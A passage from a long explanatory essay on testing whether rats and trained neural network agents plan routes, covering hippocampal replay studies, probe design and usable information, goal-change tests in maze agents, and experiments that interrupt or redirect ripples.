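When a rat strongly prefers one option, its habits already predict most of its choices, so replay can add little to the prediction. A link between replay and choice is easier to detect when the rat likes both options about equally. Tong, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*, recorded rats in a T-shaped maze during such a period. One arm always gave sugar water for four seconds, while the other gave it at first for two seconds and later for eight. The rats did not switch to the better arm at once, and for a day or two they had no clear preference.

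On the last day before the switch, the side that a rat replayed at the start of the maze matched its next choice on 65.7% of 70 trials. The match rate was 50.6% while the rats still had their old preference and 53.1% once they had switched. Replay did not reflect the previous choice in any of these periods.

We would expect this pattern if replay helps with a choice only while the choice is open, but the evidence is weak. Tong and colleagues compared each figure with a coin toss but not with one another, and with so few trials, the gap between 65.7% and 53.1% could well be due to chance. Tong and colleagues also counted mild preferences as no preference. A rat that slightly favoured the left and also replayed the left more often would raise the score even if its replays and choices were unrelated from trial to trial, as in the first table. Shuffling the replays within each rat's day would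 remove that doubt.

### Running the test on a network

An experimenter can avoid small samples by running a network through thousands of mazes. Following the lessons from the rat studies, the experimenter should train the probe on one set of mazes, test it on others, and decode the route before the agent moves. The score for each trial is how much adding the decoded route to a habit baseline improves the prediction of the agent's path. The baseline uses the start, the goal and the agent's usual behavior to predict that path.

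Trials on which the agent errs should be scored separately. Suppose that with the goal at A4 in the two-route maze, the agent takes the five-move route on 95 trials and the eleven-move route on five. A probe that always gives the shortest route is right 95% of the time but wrong on every error. If a probe gives the long route on most of those five trials before the agent has moved, it must be picking up something that leads this agent to go wrong, rather than simply solving the maze.

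Ties are useful for the same reason. With the goal at C5, in the middle of the top row, both routes take eight moves, so route length doesn't predict which way the agent will go. The experimenter needs tied mazes in which the agent's choice varies, because a fixed habit, such as always going left, could be predicted without decoding anything. Some agents draw each action at random from a set of probabilities. The result of the draw can't be predicted from activations that precede it, so a decoded route can at best match the probabilities.

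The next move is a poor target for the probe. The network has to compute that move, so a probe close enough to the output will find it in any agent, even one that never looks ahead. Later moves are a better target, as long as earlier ones don't determine them. In the ring, the first turn determines every later move, so a real experiment would need a maze with a second junction.

### What activations can add to the input

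A network that makes no random draws gives the same activations and the same action whenever it receives the same input. (For a network with memory, the input includes everything it has seen since the start.) Let $X$ be the full input, $H$ the activations and $Y$ the action. Then

$$I(H;Y \mid X) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(H;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is Shannon's mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first statement means that someone who knows the input learns nothing more about the action from the activations. The second is a case of the data processing inequality, a theorem that computing on data cannot add information to it. If the maze is deterministic too, both statements also hold for later moves. By this measure, no decoded route could ever tell an experimenter more than the board does.

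But the measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace it with one that depends on what the observer is able to compute. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense the messages contain the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but a reader without the key can use almost none of that information. They define

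$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is the set of predictors the observer may use, such as all linear probes. $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the true answer $y$ given input $x$, and $\varnothing$ means no input. $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the average surprise, in bits, of the best predictor in the set, and the usable information $I_{\mathcal V}$ is how much the input lowers it. When $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, $I_{\mathcal V}$ equals Shannon's measure. With a smaller set, computation can increase usable information, as decoding the messages does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the theorem, because the computation adds no information and only makes the existing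 information easier to use.

A variation on the two-route maze shows the difference between Shannon information and usable information. Suppose the board marks either A4 or E4, and a lamp shows whether the food is at the marked square or the other one. All four combinations are equally common, and the agent always turns towards the food. The mark and the lamp together determine the turn, so they carry one bit of Shannon information about it. But a linear probe can't combine them correctly. Its best score in bits comes from giving each turn a 50% probability every time, so the usable information is zero. If one of the network's units encodes which side the food is on, a linear probe on that unit gets the full bit.

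That is the reason to compare probes of equal capacity on the activations and on the raw input, as Bush and colleagues did. The probes also need comparable information about the board. In a Sokoban network, information passes between squares, so the activations at B1 may reflect a wall at A3. A probe given only B1 from the raw board is bound to do worse, even if the network only spreads information around. It therefore makes sense to add a baseline probe that takes the whole board as input.

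Subtracting one probe's score from the other's can still mislead. For example, an agent's activations might mark only the trials on which it will leave its usual route. A probe trained on these activations alone has no information about the usual route, so it may score below the probe trained on the board, even though the activations contain exactly what the board probe lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) solve this in *Conditional probing* by giving one probe the baseline and the activations, and the other the baseline and a row of zeros. The difference between the scores is what the activations add. They tried this on the language model ELMo, with its input layer as the baseline. Simple subtraction gave 0.16 bits of usable information about parts of speech in the second layer, and the new method gave 0.20. In a test for planning, the baseline could include the agent's habits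 as well as the board.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version of the measure that scores individual trials. The score is the gain, in bits, in the probability given to what happened, and it is negative when the extra input made the prediction worse. In the first rat table, every trial scores zero. In the second, a replay of the goal raises the predicted chance that the rat goes there from 80% to 96%. If the rat does go, the trial scores $\log_2(0.96/0.80)$, or 0.26 bits. If it goes elsewhere, the trial scores −2.32. After a replay of another arm, a visit to the goal scores −0.32 and a visit elsewhere scores 0.85. The average over all 100 trials is 0.13 bits, and about four-fifths of that comes from the 20 trials on which the rat did not go to the goal, so an experiment that leaves out these errors would miss most of the evidence.

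### Untrained networks and control tasks

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from the network's architecture rather than its training. To measure this, the experimenter runs an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights on the same boards, then trains a probe on its activations to predict the trained agent's moves. The untrained network also combines information from different squares, but no training has led it to represent a route. If its probe predicts the moves as well as the trained network's probe does, the latter's accuracy is not evidence of learned planning.

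The probe might also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk by also training probes on a control task that can only be memorised. The real task was to label each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

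| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task. But the second does nearly as well at memorising random labels, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a popular way to limit probes by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help.

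For the two-route maze, the control could assign each square a random direction that stays the same on every board. A probe that learns these directions well could also have memorised the agent's usual move in each square, so its decoded routes might only be sequences of those usual moves.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, includes a control that is even closer to the rat problem. Its probes predict whether activation patching with a given state will succeed. States from early in the model's chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state is. To account for this, the control shuffles the true labels among states from the same position. The real probes outperformed this control in all 50 cases. In a maze, the equivalent control would shuffle the agent's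 paths among trials with the same start and goal.

Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other evidence pointed the opposite way. The assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels may be wrong. Activations that clearly identify each word make any labelling by word easier to learn, and in the maze, activations that clearly identify each square would do the same for labelling by square. High accuracy on random labels is therefore a reason to distrust a probe, but it does not prove that the network lacks the route. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly concludes only that when selectivity is low, we cannot tell what the probe has used.

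### Routes that an agent considers and rejects

The main objection to the prediction test is that a good planner may represent routes it never takes, as the rats that turned back before the shock zone may have done. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, a review, concludes that the rat hippocampus regularly represents alternatives to what the animal has done or is about to do. A chess network can also find a winning move in its middle layers and then play a different one.

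*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023) reports a few suggestive cases from a maze in which some arms gave shocks. One rat twice replayed a path up a shock arm before it chose the safe arm. Another twice replayed a shock arm and then the safe arm, as if comparing them, but on trials where the experimenters had left it no choice. Nearly all the replay in the study happened elsewhere, at the main reward site between trials. The paper concludes that the replays probably did not serve to plan routes.

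If rejected routes count as evidence of planning, a match between the decoded route and the agent's path is the wrong test. Suppose an agent imagines the left-hand route on 100 trials. On 50 it predicts that the route will reach the goal and goes left, and on the other 50 it predicts a dead end and goes right. The decoded route matches the agent's path half the time, so the route alone does not predict the choice. An experimenter who also knows what the agent expected can predict every choice. The test should therefore be whether the route and the agent's evaluation of it together predict the choice better than habit does.

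The planning agent that Jensen and colleagues built meets this standard, since it became more likely to follow rollouts that reached the goal and less likely to follow those that didn't. But even before a rollout had any effect, the agent was more likely than chance to make the rollout's first move, because it drew its imagined and real moves from the same policy. Some of the match between a decoded route and the agent's next move can therefore arise without the route influencing the move.

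Many reinforcement-learning agents output an estimate of future reward, which an experimenter could record along with the route. Nobody can yet read the equivalent from a rat in the eight-arm maze. Gillespie's negative result is therefore not conclusive, since replays that encouraged a visit and replays that discouraged one could have cancelled out. But this possibility is fairly narrow, because the rats would have had to approach and avoid the replayed arms about equally often, and another brain area would have had to pick out the relevant replays from a much larger number that showed old goals and other arms.

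Allowing for rejected routes also makes the test easier to abuse, because an experimenter could explain away every failed prediction as an option the agent had rejected. To prevent this, the experimenter has to set a rule before collecting data for which decoded route the agent will take, such as the one it values most or the last one it represents before moving.

An agent may also prepare a contingency plan, a second route in case the first is blocked. It won't use this route on most trials, so the experimenter can score it only when the first route is blocked, for instance by closing that route after the agent has set off. The two-route maze is too simple for this test because an agent that meets a wall in a ring can only turn back. In a maze with two possible detours, the experimenter could decode the fallback route at the start, block the first route, and check whether the agent takes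 the decoded detour more often than its habits and the sight of the new wall would predict.

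## Does the route change when the goal moves?

When an animal runs to a familiar goal, decoded routes can match its behaviour whether it plans each trip or follows a habit. In the goal-change test, experimenters move the food to distinguish the two. They often change the maze layout or the animal's appetite instead, or change several things at once, and each change tests for something different.

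### Moving the goal, blocking the path, spoiling the reward

In the two-route maze, an experimenter could move the goal from A4 to E4, put a wall at A2, or leave the food at A4 and feed the agent until it wants no more. Moving the goal tests whether the decoded route depends on where the reward is, and adding the wall tests whether it depends on which squares connect. Feeding the agent changes neither the maze nor the food's location, so the route should change only if it depends on what the food is worth to the agent.

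Of the three, a moved goal is the easiest to handle without planning. An agent could use a successor representation, which is a table of how often it expects to reach each place from where it is, with later visits counting for less. The value of a first step $a$ is then

$$V(a) = \sum_s M(a,s)\,R(s)$$

where $M(a,s)$ is the table's entry for reaching square $s$ after that step, and $R(s)$ is the reward at $s$. Suppose the agent keeps one set of entries for going left round the ring and another for going right, counts only its first arrival at each square, and discounts by 0.9 per move. With the goal at A4, a step left leaves four more moves and is worth $0.9^4$, or 0.66. A step right leaves ten and is worth 0.35. When the goal moves to E4, only $R$ changes. The two values swap, and the agent turns right at once without having simulated a route.

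This agent fails when the wall is at A2, because its table still gives 0.66 for going left until the agent walks the maze again and corrects the entries. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* gives this poor adaptation to structural changes as a reason to doubt that rats rely on such a table, which also depends on the agent's habits. Rerouting around a blocked path is therefore better evidence of planning than rerouting to a moved goal.

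### Replanning and relearning

An agent replans if it uses what it already knows about the maze to work out a new route. It relearns if new rewards gradually change its values or habits. Either way, the agent ends up going to the new goal, so the main difference is how much new experience it needs.

When the goal moves to E4, a value learner that updates one step at a time without replay learns the new route backward from the goal. Its first successful run along the right-hand route raises the value of only the last step, from E3 to E4. The second run raises the value of the step before. The first step out of C1 gains value on the fifth run, so the agent needs five rewards before its learned values give it any reason to go right. An agent that replans only needs to find out where the food is, so it needs no new rewards if it can see the new goal.

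By this standard, it looks more like the rats in the eight-arm maze were relearning, since their replay of a new goal took about five rewards to rise reliably above chance. But counting rewards can mislead if the animal has time to rest, because one backward replay from E4 could update all five steps after a single reward. The rat would then turn right on its next run without planning at C1.

Reward revaluation, a standard test in people, has the same problem. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, 24 participants played a thief choosing which buildings to rob. A first choice led to one of two places, where a second choice led to money. Participants later experienced new rewards at the second stage only, then returned to the start. Someone who immediately changes their first choice cannot have learned the change by repeating the whole journey, but they may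 have worked it out while resting. The study linked offline replay to later replanning, which suggests that some did.

Wimmer and colleagues avoided much of this delay. Their task switched at random between two environments that participants had to keep in memory, and they measured the brain's magnetic fields before each choice. When planning was useful, replay strengthened for the environment relevant to that choice. Slow relearning can't explain a change this fast. But participants already knew both environments, so they could have retrieved routes they had prepared earlier.

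### Replay that bends round new walls

Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, moved both the barriers and the goal. Their arena was 90 centimetres square, with nine wells. Before each session they placed six barriers in twelve possible slots, which allows 924 layouts, and picked a new Home well. The barriers were made of clear plastic rods, so rats could see and smell through them. On alternate trials the chocolate was at Home, and on the others a light marked the well to visit. Jensen and colleagues later used these recordings to compare successful and unsuccessful replays.

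To measure whether replay went around the barriers, Widloski and Foster cut each decoded path into short pieces. A piece scored high if it ran parallel to a nearby barrier and low if it ran straight at one. They then compared the session's average score with the average the same replays would have had under each of the other 923 layouts. In 27 of 31 sessions with barriers, the score was higher for the real layout than for at least 95% of the alternatives. The effect extended almost 18 centimetres from the barriers and did not depend on which way the rat was facing, so the rats were probably not just reacting to a barrier in front of them.

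The replays also followed the new goal. When a rat paused at another well, its replays ended at Home more often than elsewhere, and the rat was more likely to visit Home after a replay that ended there. Widloski and Foster changed both the walls and the goal between sessions, but they scored the replays against each separately, so the double change confounds the results less than it might have.

Most of the place-cell map stayed the same between neighbouring sessions. Individual cells' firing maps were stable in 58% of comparisons, and the whole population's activity at a given spot was stable in 87%. A change in the place cells themselves is therefore unlikely to explain the new routes, and the rats were representing new paths through largely the same map.

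That is good evidence that replay reflects the current layout, but weaker evidence of planning, because a rat could learn which places connect and then replay paths through them without searching for a route. In *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, simulated replay follows new barriers as soon as the model receives information about them, even though the model is not looking for a goal. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* describes a virtual rat that first re-explores the changed maze, which alters the connections between its place cells. Its replay then stops at the new walls, and the rat reaches the goal by a detour in every test.

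Widloski and Foster favour a similar change in connections as one explanation of their results. Some replays still went through the barriers, and a simulated network did the same when its connections mixed the old layout with the new one. The rats' replay adapted quickly within each session, but the rats were moving among the barriers throughout and had time to learn the layout. For a related reason, Jensen and colleagues had to discard the first Home trial of every session, when the rat did not yet know where Home was. To rule out relearning, an experimenter would need to decode the detour after the rat had seen the barrier but before it had walked around it.

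*Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* reports that rats kept replaying a detour after the experimenters had closed it. The rats' place cells changed their firing strongly when the detour opened, so the stable map that Widloski and Foster found is not universal.

### When the rat wants something else

Carey (2015) kept the maze the same and changed what the rats wanted. The rats were deprived of either food or water, then ran a T-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. Four rats completed 19 daily sessions, and the deprivation switched between sessions. As expected, the rats went more often to whichever they lacked.

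Their replay shifted the opposite way, with thirsty rats replaying the food arm more and hungry rats the water arm. This happened even while the rats rested before the day's first run, when replay shifted in the opposite direction to behaviour in 13 of 15 switches, so the new day's experience cannot have caused it. The rats also did not seem to be simply catching up on the arm they had neglected the day before, since a very one-sided day did not lead to a stronger bias the next morning.

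This result is a problem for the view that replay is a plan. The replay responded to the change in value before any new reward, but it pointed to the outcome the rat wanted less. A quick update is evidence of replanning only if the new route suits the new goal. However, the analysis became inconclusive when it included only forward sequences (p = 0.10) or only the part of the maze beyond the choice point (p = 0.29). Those replays would most resemble a plan, so the experiment provides weaker evidence about them than about replay in general.

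A change in reward can also alter how often replay happens without altering where it leads. In *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, rats ran a familiar track with a reward at each end. When the reward at one end grew, backward replay there rose from 0.0033 to 0.0128 events per second in rats given saline. The extra events repeated the same path in reverse, so the goal-change test has to score where a replayed path leads rather than how often replay occurs.

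### A goal the rat has seen but never reached

If a rat has never visited a place, its decoded route there cannot come from a memory of walking it. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015) let four rats run up the stem of a T-shaped track while a see-through barrier blocked both arms. They then put food in one arm, in view of the rat, and let the rat rest for at least an hour. After the rest, they removed the barrier and the rats ran both arms.

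The rats had not yet entered either arm, so there were no place fields to decode. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues instead searched the earlier rest for the order in which cells fired on the later runs. The order for the arm with food appeared in 7.37% of bursts, against 4.86% expected by chance. The order for the other arm appeared in 4.41%, close to chance, as did the order for the food arm before the rats had seen the food (4.74%). When the barrier came down, all four rats turned towards the arm where the food had been.

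No new reward preceded the change, which rules out learning from rewards received in that arm. But the sequences were as likely to run away from the food as towards it, and they came during a long rest, so they may have prepared a map of the arm without choosing a route. The method also cannot rule out that the cells fired in some order during rest and only later came to represent places along the arm in that order. *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* reports sequences that matched its detour before the rats had experienced it, so a match with a later path is not enough evidence on its own. The difference between the two arms is better evidence because it shows that seeing the food mattered.

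### Sweeps that point at the goal

Hippocampal sequences also occur while an animal is moving. As a rat moves, activity in its hippocampus oscillates 6 to 12 times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. Within each cycle, place cells fire in a sequence representing positions that start near the rat, or just behind it, and usually run ahead. These are called theta sequences or theta sweeps. Andrew Wikenheiser and David Redish recorded them in 2015 from rats that were deciding whether to wait for delayed food or move on. The sequences reached further ahead when the rat was heading for a more distant goal. When the rat arrived, how far they reached no longer depended on where the trip had begun.

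How far a sweep reaches does not show that it is aimed at the goal, since a rat on a track is usually facing the goal. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a maze of hexagonal platforms to separate the direction of the goal from the direction the rat was facing. A rat waited on one platform for about ten seconds, then chose between two neighbouring platforms that the experimenters had raised, neither of which had to lie in the direction of the goal. Across 137,651 sweeps from five rats, the sweeps pointed towards the unmarked goal more consistently than in the direction the rat was moving or facing. After the goal changed, the sweeps pointed more towards the new goal than the old one in the four rats tested (p = 0.022).

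The sweeps were also better aimed before correct choices than before mistakes, but their direction did not predict which way the rat would move next. They pointed straight at the goal even where no straight path existed. Neil Burgess, one of the researchers, said in Mesa (2026), *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, that this happened "even though the rat can never go there". A signal that gave only the direction of the food would also pass the goal-change test, though it would contain no route. Yu and colleagues reproduced the sweeps in a model that feeds the direction of the goal into a network of direction cells and does not compare paths.

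Moving the goal and blocking the path are therefore best used together. In the two-route maze with the goal at A4, a pointer from C1 runs diagonally through the solid block, while a route follows the corridor. A wall at A2 doesn't change the pointer, but it should send the route the other way around the block.

Mesa also reports an experiment from Edvard Moser's laboratory in which rats chased food dangling from a string. When a rat lost track of the food, its sweeps turned towards the food before the rat did. We would expect this order if the represented direction led the behaviour. However, Moser's interpretation is closer to attention, and an animal may attend to a target before turning without planning how to reach it.

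Not every study has found sweeps directed at the goal. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* found that rats learning a new goal soon represented it during ripples, but not that their theta sequences were goal-directed. During learning, the sequences swept ahead faster when the rats searched at random than when they headed for the goal. The studies used different tasks, and goal-directed sweeps may appear only in some of them.

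### The test on a network

With a network, the experimenter can rule out slow learning by freezing the weights. The goal can also move in plain view, so the agent does not have to find it by trial and error. The procedure is:

1. Train the agent, then freeze its weights. Train the probe on other mazes and freeze that too, because a probe retrained after the change could learn the new route by itself.
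2. Start an episode and decode the route before every move. If the network runs its layers several times per move, decode after every pass.
3. Move the goal in the agent's input and change nothing else. Run a copy of the episode in which the goal stays put, and another in which some irrelevant mark moves instead.
4. Record the first pass at which the decoded route leads to the new goal, and the first move that differs from the unchanged copy.
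5. Repeat over many mazes, including goals that never occurred in training, and check how often the route changes before the move does.

Suppose the agent has gone from C1 to B1 on its way to A4 when the goal moves to E4. Turning back takes six moves, and carrying on round the ring takes ten. The labels for the new route should be "right" at C1, D1 and E1, then "up" at E2, E3 and E4. The label at C1 doesn't count, because it is only the next move. If the network runs three passes per move, and the labels at E1, E2 and E3 change on the second pass, the route has changed before the agent turns back. If those labels appear only after the agent has reached D1, the behaviour changed first, so the route cannot have guided the turn.

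The experimenter should move the goal to E4 while the agent is at B1 or A1, when turning back is still shorter than carrying on. At A2 both routes take eight moves, and from A3 carrying on is quicker, so an agent that keeps going from A3 has done nothing wrong. To test a goal that training never included, the experimenter could use E5 while the agent is at B1, where turning back takes seven moves and carrying on takes nine.

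Even with frozen weights, a recurrent network can learn within an episode by storing recent rewards in its activity. The experimenter should count the rewards the agent collects after the goal moves, as well as the moves it makes. If the route changes before the agent has collected any, the change cannot come from that kind of learning, though it may still come from a stored response to the new goal. The experimenter can test for a stored response by blocking a path, which in Sokoban can be done by changing the walls mid-level.

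Another version of the test edits the network's internal representation of the goal but not the picture of the board. The experimenter trains a probe to detect which square holds the goal. To steer the network, the experimenter then subtracts the "goal here" direction from the activations at A4 and adds it at E4, while the input still shows the goal at A4. The edit has to be repeated on each pass because the network may read the board again and undo it.

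If the labels at E1, E2 and E3 change, the network has computed a new route from its representation of the goal's location, because the edit did not touch those squares. Changes in the route scores at A4 and E4 are not evidence of this, since adding the goal direction there could shift them directly. If the agent heads right but the decoded route still goes left, the goal representation must be influencing the action without going through the decoded route. Experiments with hungry and thirsty rats were a rough version of this test, since the maze looked the same and only the animal's internal state differed.

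### The agent that sticks to an old plan

An agent may plan well at the start of an episode and then stop checking where the goal is. If the goal moves while the agent is at B1, it will still walk to A4. This agent fails the test but still counts as planning under Bush and colleagues' definition. Such agents are likely if the goal never moved mid-episode in training, because checking would not have increased their reward. Jensen and colleagues' planning agent simulated routes mostly at the start of a trial, so it might also miss a later change.

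It helps to record the route and the behaviour separately:

| | Behaviour follows the new goal | Behaviour keeps to the old goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Decoded route changes** | Passes, if the route changes first | The agent represents the new route but does not act on it |
| **Decoded route stays the same** | The decoded route is not guiding behaviour | An outdated plan or a habit |

The rats that kept replaying an old goal in the eight-arm maze belong in the bottom left. They had stopped going to that goal, so their replay was not a plan they were still following.

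In the bottom right, a goal that never occurred in training again helps to tell a plan from a habit, provided the experimenter sets it before the episode starts. The experimenter can also let the agent walk to A4, find nothing and choose again. If the agent then represents the route to E4 before setting off, it could plan for the new goal but had not done so earlier.

An agent that carries on along its old route may also have decided that replanning was not worth the effort. Turning back saves four moves at B1 but only two at A1, so an agent that turns back at B1 and carries on from A1 may be weighing the moves saved against the effort of replanning. A larger ring would allow savings of ten or twenty moves. If the agent ignored those too, there would be little reason to think it did more than plan once at the start.

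## Does success depend on the route?

A decoded route can match the agent's path and follow the goal without affecting what the agent chooses, so the intervention test is needed. In rats, researchers have mostly run this test by interrupting ripples. The rats then learn some tasks more slowly, but the most direct evidence so far suggests that they make their next choice about as well without the ripples.

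### Three causal claims

Suppose a rat at C1 in the two-route maze replays the left-hand route and then walks it to A4. "The replay caused the choice" could mean any of these:

- The rat needs the event. If the experimenter blocks every replay at C1, the rat goes the wrong way more often.
- The rat needs the content. Blocking replays of the left-hand route does harm, while blocking the same number of other replays does not.
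- The content directs the choice. If the experimenter replaces the replay with one of the right-hand route, the rat turns right.

A ripple involves a large burst of firing, so losing it might disrupt the rest of the brain regardless of which path it represented. The content might also matter only as a memory of where the food is, while another process chooses the route. Redirection is the hardest result to explain away, because general disruption is unlikely to send an animal down a route the experimenter chose in advance.

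### Interrupting and lengthening ripples

The early experiments interrupted ripples after training. *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009) found that rats then did worse on a spatial task, which is evidence about memory storage. In *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012) interrupted ripples while rats were awake and working on the task.

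The track was shaped like a W, and rats earned food by visiting its arms in the order centre, left, centre, right. From an outer arm, the rat only had to return to the centre (an inbound trip). From the centre, it had to choose the outer arm it had not just visited (an outbound trip), so it needed to remember where it had been. Whenever the electrodes picked up a ripple, an electrical pulse ended it within 25 milliseconds and suppressed the cells' firing for about 100 milliseconds. Four control rats received the same pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds later, which left the ripple's spikes intact, and four others had no implant.

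Over eight days, the six rats with interrupted ripples did worse on outbound trips but performed normally on inbound ones. Each of them learned the outbound rule more slowly than any of the other eight rats. Their place fields were as stable as those of the control rats, so the pulses had not disrupted their spatial map. This is good evidence that rats need ripples for outbound trips, but those trips require remembering the last arm as well as choosing the next one, and ripples could support either or both.

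In 2019, another group lengthened ripples in rats on a similar track, where the rats waited 20 seconds before each outbound choice. A pulse of light timed to each ripple roughly doubled its length. The rats made more correct outbound choices and reached 80% correct sooner, while their performance on inbound trips did not change. The same light at a random delay after each ripple produced artificial ripples but did not improve performance.

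The recordings suggest why. New cells fired during the lengthened part of a ripple. Many had place fields on the side arms, and these tended to represent the same arm as the cells already active. The light therefore seems to have extended a sequence the hippocampus had started. The artificial ripples contained little spatial information, so the contrast between them and the lengthened ripples hints that content matters. But the experimenters did not choose which arm the extra spikes would represent, and they could not have predicted from the light alone which way a rat would turn.

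### Three tasks without a deficit

Deceuninck and colleagues tested whether rats need awake ripples to remember new locations for seconds or minutes. They interrupted ripples in three tasks, with five rats in each. The rats already knew the rules, but the correct arms changed on every trial or every day, so the rats could not rely on old memories.

| Task | Measure | Ripples interrupted | Delayed pulse | No pulse |
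|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit four arms, then the other four | Trials without an error | 68% | 73% | 72% |
| Return to the same four arms all day | Final trials without an error | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| Visit four arms in a fixed order | Correct visits near the end | 85% | 87% | 85% |

None of the differences was significant. The rats also didn't take longer to choose, which they might have done if they had been less sure.

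The null result has limits. In the first task, the 99% confidence intervals run from 57% to 77% with interruption and from 63% to 81% with the delayed pulse, so the data are compatible with a drop of ten points. The equipment took about 37 milliseconds to detect a ripple, by which time more than half of a typical short ripple was over. Deceuninck and colleagues also had no positive control, meaning a task in which interruption did make the same rats perform worse. Widloski and Foster found that replay can occur without ripples, so the rats probably kept some replay throughout.

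Deceuninck and colleagues conclude that awake ripples affect behaviour over more than an hour, by gradually improving what the rat knows. They also suggest that rats may need ripples for short-term spatial memory only while a task is new. That would explain why Jadhav's rats, which were still learning the rule, did badly. Both explanations count against the idea that a rat must replay a route each time it chooses one.

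### Disrupting one memory and sparing another

Blocking ripples is an imprecise way to block routes, because only a minority of ripples during sleep accompany memory reactivation, according to *Large sharp-wave ripples promote hippocampo-cortical memory reactivation and consolidation*. To test whether the content matters, the experimenter has to decode a burst as it happens and decide whether to disrupt it based on what it encodes.

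*Assembly-specific disruption of hippocampal replay leads to selective memory deficit* (Gridchyn, Schönenberger and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which rats learned where food was hidden on two boards, then slept while a computer disrupted replay of one board and spared replay of the other. The rats later had trouble finding the food on the first board but not on the second (IST Austria, *The librarian of memory*, 2020). Because each rat had both memories during the same sleep, a general effect of the light used to disrupt replay can't easily explain the difference.

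Gridchyn's (2018) thesis describes the experiment in detail. It covered 21 sessions in four rats, and each session included four hours of sleep. The computer detected bursts of firing an average of 17 milliseconds before the corresponding ripples. On waking data, the decoder identified the board correctly 97.5% of the time, excluding the fifth of cases in which it was least confident. During sleep, the light disrupted about 80% of the bursts and spared only those that most clearly depicted the control board. It must therefore have disrupted some bursts depicting the control board too, which would tend to make the measured difference smaller.

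The light cut the firing of 457 cells by at least a quarter, but it at least doubled the firing of 732 others because it also shut down cells that normally inhibit them. The experiment is better described as scrambling a memory's replay than as deleting it. When the rats relearned the first board, the same cells represented the food again, so the memory had survived but the rats had been unable to retrieve it.

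This is the strongest evidence in rats that the content of replay matters. But the disrupted replay was of a whole board and happened during sleep, so the evidence doesn't show whether a rat needs to replay a particular route before it sets off.

### Changing what the hippocampus represents

Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, used rewards to try to control which locations waking rats represented in the hippocampus. Six rats stayed near the centre of a Y-shaped maze while a computer decoded their hippocampal activity every 6 milliseconds. When the activity represented the far end of a chosen arm, a tone sounded and the rat could collect a reward at the centre. The rats came to represent the target about twice as often as in earlier sessions, when reward had depended on which way they turned their heads.

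Only 1% to 4% of the rewarded representations ran down the arm as a sequence. Most jumped straight to the target or included only the target. The rats had therefore learned to bring a place to mind, but seldom a route. The task also gave them no choice of path, so the representation could not have redirected them. Coulter and colleagues cite earlier work in which artificially activating a remote representation was enough to produce the behaviour associated with it. That is closer to redirection, but representing a place does not specify the route to it.

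A better test would replace one replayed route with another just before a choice and see which way the animal goes. The equipment for this is nearly ready, but nobody appears to have used such methods to do it. *RealtimeDecoder* describes software that can react to decoded activity within tens of milliseconds, fast enough to identify a replayed route and cut it short. Inserting a different route is harder. *Inhibitory mechanisms of memory reactivation* (2026) reports using tiny lights to make chosen groups of hippocampal cells fire together in mice. The cells formed lasting groups if they fired in fast bursts.

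### Harm now or harm later

Jadhav and colleagues interrupted ripples throughout each session, so a rat that chose badly on day seven may have lacked a replay just before that choice, or it may have learned less over the previous six days. Slower learning would not be evidence of planning. But it may not explain all the errors, because three control rats that had already completed eight days of training got worse when the researchers interrupted their ripples on days nine and ten. Those interruptions also covered whole sessions, however, including pauses in which a rat might have been storing a memory of the arm it had just visited.

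Interfering with brain activity around ripples can impair learning even when there is no route to plan. Nokia, Mikkonen and colleagues (2012), in *Disrupting neural activity related to awake-state sharp wave-ripple complexes prevents hippocampal learning*, taught rabbits to blink in response to a signal. The rabbits learned especially poorly when a bright light followed their ripples. The light left the ripples intact but set off a theta rhythm, so it may have impaired learning by changing the state of the hippocampus.

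The simplest remedy is to decide at random, before each choice, whether to interrupt replay. Suppose a rat with intact replay chooses correctly 90% of the time. If it scores 70% on interrupted trials and 90% on uninterrupted ones, the interruption affects the choice at hand. If it scores 70% on both after a week of interruptions, it has probably learned less.

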